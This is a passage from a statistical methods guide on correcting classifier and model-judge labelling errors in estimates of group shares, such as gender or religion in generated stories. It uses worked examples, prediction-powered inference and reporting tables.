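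Correction gets harder with more groups because there are more error rates to estimate: six for three groups and 42 for seven. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and favoured the middle ones, then corrected its results using 200 papers with known grades. The correction improved the counts for five of the six grades, though only barely for "weak reject", and made the count for "strong accept" slightly worse. The true number of weak rejects was 300. The judge's labels gave 322 on average, and the corrected figure was 280, with a standard error more than three times as large. Merging rare categories makes the estimates more stable but hides the groups the evaluator may care about most.

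Even a highly accurate classifier can still need correction. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two image models. For one model, a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy produced an estimate of the gender share that was off by 4.98% of the true value. A correction based on the classifier's error rates reduced this error to 0.62%. An earlier study that used the same type of classifier had reported a 2.35% improvement in fairness, which is smaller than the uncorrected error.

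### When the correction fails

Dividing by Youden's J magnifies every error in the observed share. For the Chinese names that genderize.io labelled poorly, J is 0.57 + 0.87 − 1 = 0.44, so an error of one percentage point becomes 2.3 points. When J is zero, the labeller is equally likely to call Muslim and non-Muslim characters Muslim, so its labels contain no information about the share.

The formula can also give impossible answers. With the classifier from the first example, an observed share of 4% gives a corrected share of −1.3%. Either chance made the observed share unusually low or the assumed error rates don't fit these texts.

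Error rates come from a validation sample, a set of cases with known answers. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a health survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The validation sample for the test had 221 people with HIV and only 32 without, and one of those 32 tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1.0%. One person's result in the validation sample therefore changes the estimate more than any plausible refinement of the formula would.

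For a rare group, it matters most to estimate the classifier's specificity precisely. Suppose the evaluator in the first example has a very large number of stories and checks the classifier on 100 Muslim and 100 other characters. The 95% interval around the corrected 5% is about ±5.4 percentage points. Checking 400 more Muslim characters leaves it at ±5.4, while checking 400 more of the others narrows it to ±2.5. The sample also can't consist only of characters the classifier labelled Muslim, because that would leave out the Muslim characters it missed.

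Even a large validation sample is misleading if the labeller's error rates on it differ from those on the texts being measured. Suppose that 10% of the characters in two models' stories are Muslim. Model X often mentions prayer or Ramadan, and the classifier finds 80% of its Muslim characters. Model Y gives only names, and the classifier finds 60%. For both models, the classifier also wrongly labels 5% of the other characters as Muslim. The observed shares are then 12.5% for X and 10.5% for Y. Correcting both with X's error rates gives 10% and 7.3%, which widens the false gap. Error rates can also differ between languages and prompts. The gender software that Feng and colleagues tested matched people less often in French and Chinese than in English. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked 5th for agreement with reference labels on one benchmark but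 19th on another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how bad this can get. Two judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from an academic test. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates from one judge, whose J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

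| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models with shared error rates gives a narrow interval that misses the true value, which is worse than not correcting. Using separate error rates avoids this, but the interval is then too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before comparing the models. A clear difference between the two J values is a reason not to share error rates, but a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

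Labelling errors can also depend on the outcome the evaluator wants to compare. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is 70% race A and 30% race B, and the poor one is the reverse. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. But if software infers each applicant's race from their neighbourhood, everyone it labels A gets a loan and nobody it labels B does, so the gap appears to be 100 points. A model judge could make the same mistake with generated stories if it labelled star students white and struggling students Black whenever a story didn't state their race, and the evaluator could then mistake the judge's stereotype for a pattern in the stories.

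### Adding a random human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator has software label all the texts and people label a random sample of them, then uses the sample to measure how far the software's average is off. For a share or any other average, the estimate is

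software's average on the remaining texts − average of (software's label − human label) in the sample.

Suppose a model writes 10,400 stories, each with a woman or a man as the main character. People label a random 400, with these results:

| | Software: woman | Software: man | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: woman | 156 | 28 | 184 |
| People: man | 8 | 208 | 216 |
| All | 164 | 236 | 400 |

In the sample, the software finds 41% women and people find 46%, so the software's figure is five points too low. In the other 10,000 stories, the software finds 40% women. Adding five points gives a corrected estimate of 45%.

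The variance of this estimate is the variance of the individual differences divided by 400, plus the variance of the software's labels divided by 10,000. That is 0.0875/400 + 0.24/10,000, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.1 percentage points. Using only the 400 human labels would give 46% ± 4.9 percentage points. To match the narrower interval without the software, people would have to label about 1,020 stories.

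A poor labeller makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. In the basic version, it can even make the interval wider than human labels alone would. Later versions prevent this by weighting the software's labels, and the weight can be close to zero if the labels are uninformative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies such a version to comparisons of two systems. With the best weight and far more machine scores than human ones, the proportion of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and machine score differences. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. A judge of cultural relevance that agrees weakly with people would therefore save very little human labelling.

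The method also works for the average entropy within answers, which the Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct directly. Human annotators label every person in a random sample of answers. The evaluator then calculates each answer's entropy once from the human labels and once from the software's, and uses the average difference as the correction. For pooled entropy, the evaluator corrects the shares before calculating the entropy.

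The human-labelled texts have to be a random sample of the texts being measured. If raters skip the stories they find difficult, both the corrected estimate and one based on the human labels alone will be biased, as Song, Kluger and colleagues note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). They also warn against using the same labels twice. An evaluator who picks the judge's prompt because it does well on the 400 stories will underestimate the judge's errors, and needs a fresh human-labelled sample for the correction.

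Each model also needs its own human-labelled sample. The classifier of Muslim characters overstates a true share of 5% by 3.75 points but understates a share of 50% by 7.5 points, so subtracting 3.75 points from the second result would increase its error. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this change, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is the better choice when only the makeup of the text changes. Prediction-powered inference is safer when the errors may change and the evaluator can afford new human labels.

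### Conclusions that depend on the labeller

Without correction, two equally accurate labellers can give different results. Suppose half of a model's characters are women. One labeller labels every woman correctly but mislabels 20% of the men as women, and another labels every man correctly but mislabels 20% of the women as men. Both are 90% accurate, but the first gives a figure of 60% women and the second 40%.

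Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observed something similar in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where ten models judged whether answers were correct. The design of the test rarely changed accuracy much, but switching models shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and using detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often choices such as the model and the prompt lead to false conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. The best of these models, since replaced, led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, the researchers could produce a statistically significant one by choosing among the models and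 a few paraphrased prompts.

Their results also show that statistical corrections can hide real differences. False positives were around 10% with 100 human labels alone, and 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. So an evaluator who finds no significant difference after correction can't conclude that two models are equally diverse.

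Repeating the analysis with a second automated labeller is useful but can't replace human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. The resulting rankings of nine chatbots correlated with the human ranking at between 0.17 and 0.89 (Kendall's tau). Two judges from different companies each matched the human result in 22 of 23 clear comparisons between chatbots, but both got the same one wrong, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

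### What correction cannot repair

These methods all treat the human labels as correct. Suppose half the characters are women, but raters assume that a fifth of these women are men because they are surgeons or engineers. The methods would then move the estimated share of women towards 40%.

Random human mistakes are less serious, but they make a labeller's accuracy hard to interpret. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses a confusion matrix from 1,761 human-labelled cases to correct the estimated shares of different kinds of speakers at city council meetings. Its software matched the human labels 87.7% of the time, and the paper calls this a lower bound on accuracy because some of the human labels were wrong. Calling it a lower bound is reasonable if people and software make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to rely on the same stereotypes, they will agree on some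 wrong labels, and the true accuracy could be lower than 87.7%.

Correction can't fix a poorly chosen construct either. A perfect labeller would still report an even gender split in the story with nine male surgeons and nine women in the waiting room. Correction also doesn't help when people and software must both choose "woman" or "man" for a character whose gender the text never gives, even if they agree every time.

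### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to see which choices affected it. The table shows what a report on the 10,400 stories might contain. It uses the earlier figures and adds invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Equal shares of women and men within each occupation |
| Categories | Woman, man, non-binary (none found), unmarked |
| Prompts | All five wordings in full, with the model version, date, temperature and number of answers for each |
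| Unmarked people | 2,600 further stories gave no gender; counted separately and left out of the shares |
| Labeller | Model version and full instructions, fixed before labelling began |
| Errors by group | Labelled 85% of women correctly (95% interval 79% to 89%) and 96% of men (93% to 98%) |
| Rater pool | 24 people in Kenya, India and Britain, three per story, with their agreement and a link to the instructions |
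| Result | 40% women before correction, 45% after (95% interval 42% to 48%) |
| Variation between prompts | 38% to 51% women across the five wordings |

Publishing both the raw and the corrected result shows how much the correction changes the result. Fiedler also asks researchers to say which uncertainty their intervals include, since an interval based only on the number of stories ignores uncertainty about the labeller's errors. No simple formula gives an interval for entropy that includes both kinds of uncertainty, but the evaluator can resample the stories and the human-labelled cases many times, repeat the correction each time, and report the range of the resulting scores. A comparison of two models should report the labeller's error rates separately for each model. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the labelling model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination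 tried.

The report should also include some of the labeller's mistakes, with the passages it mislabelled. In the example, the software labelled 28 women as men. If these are spread across the occupations, the average correction is probably adequate. If 25 of them are engineers, the software is probably using the job as a clue to gender, and the evaluator needs to measure its errors separately for each occupation before comparing engineers with nurses.
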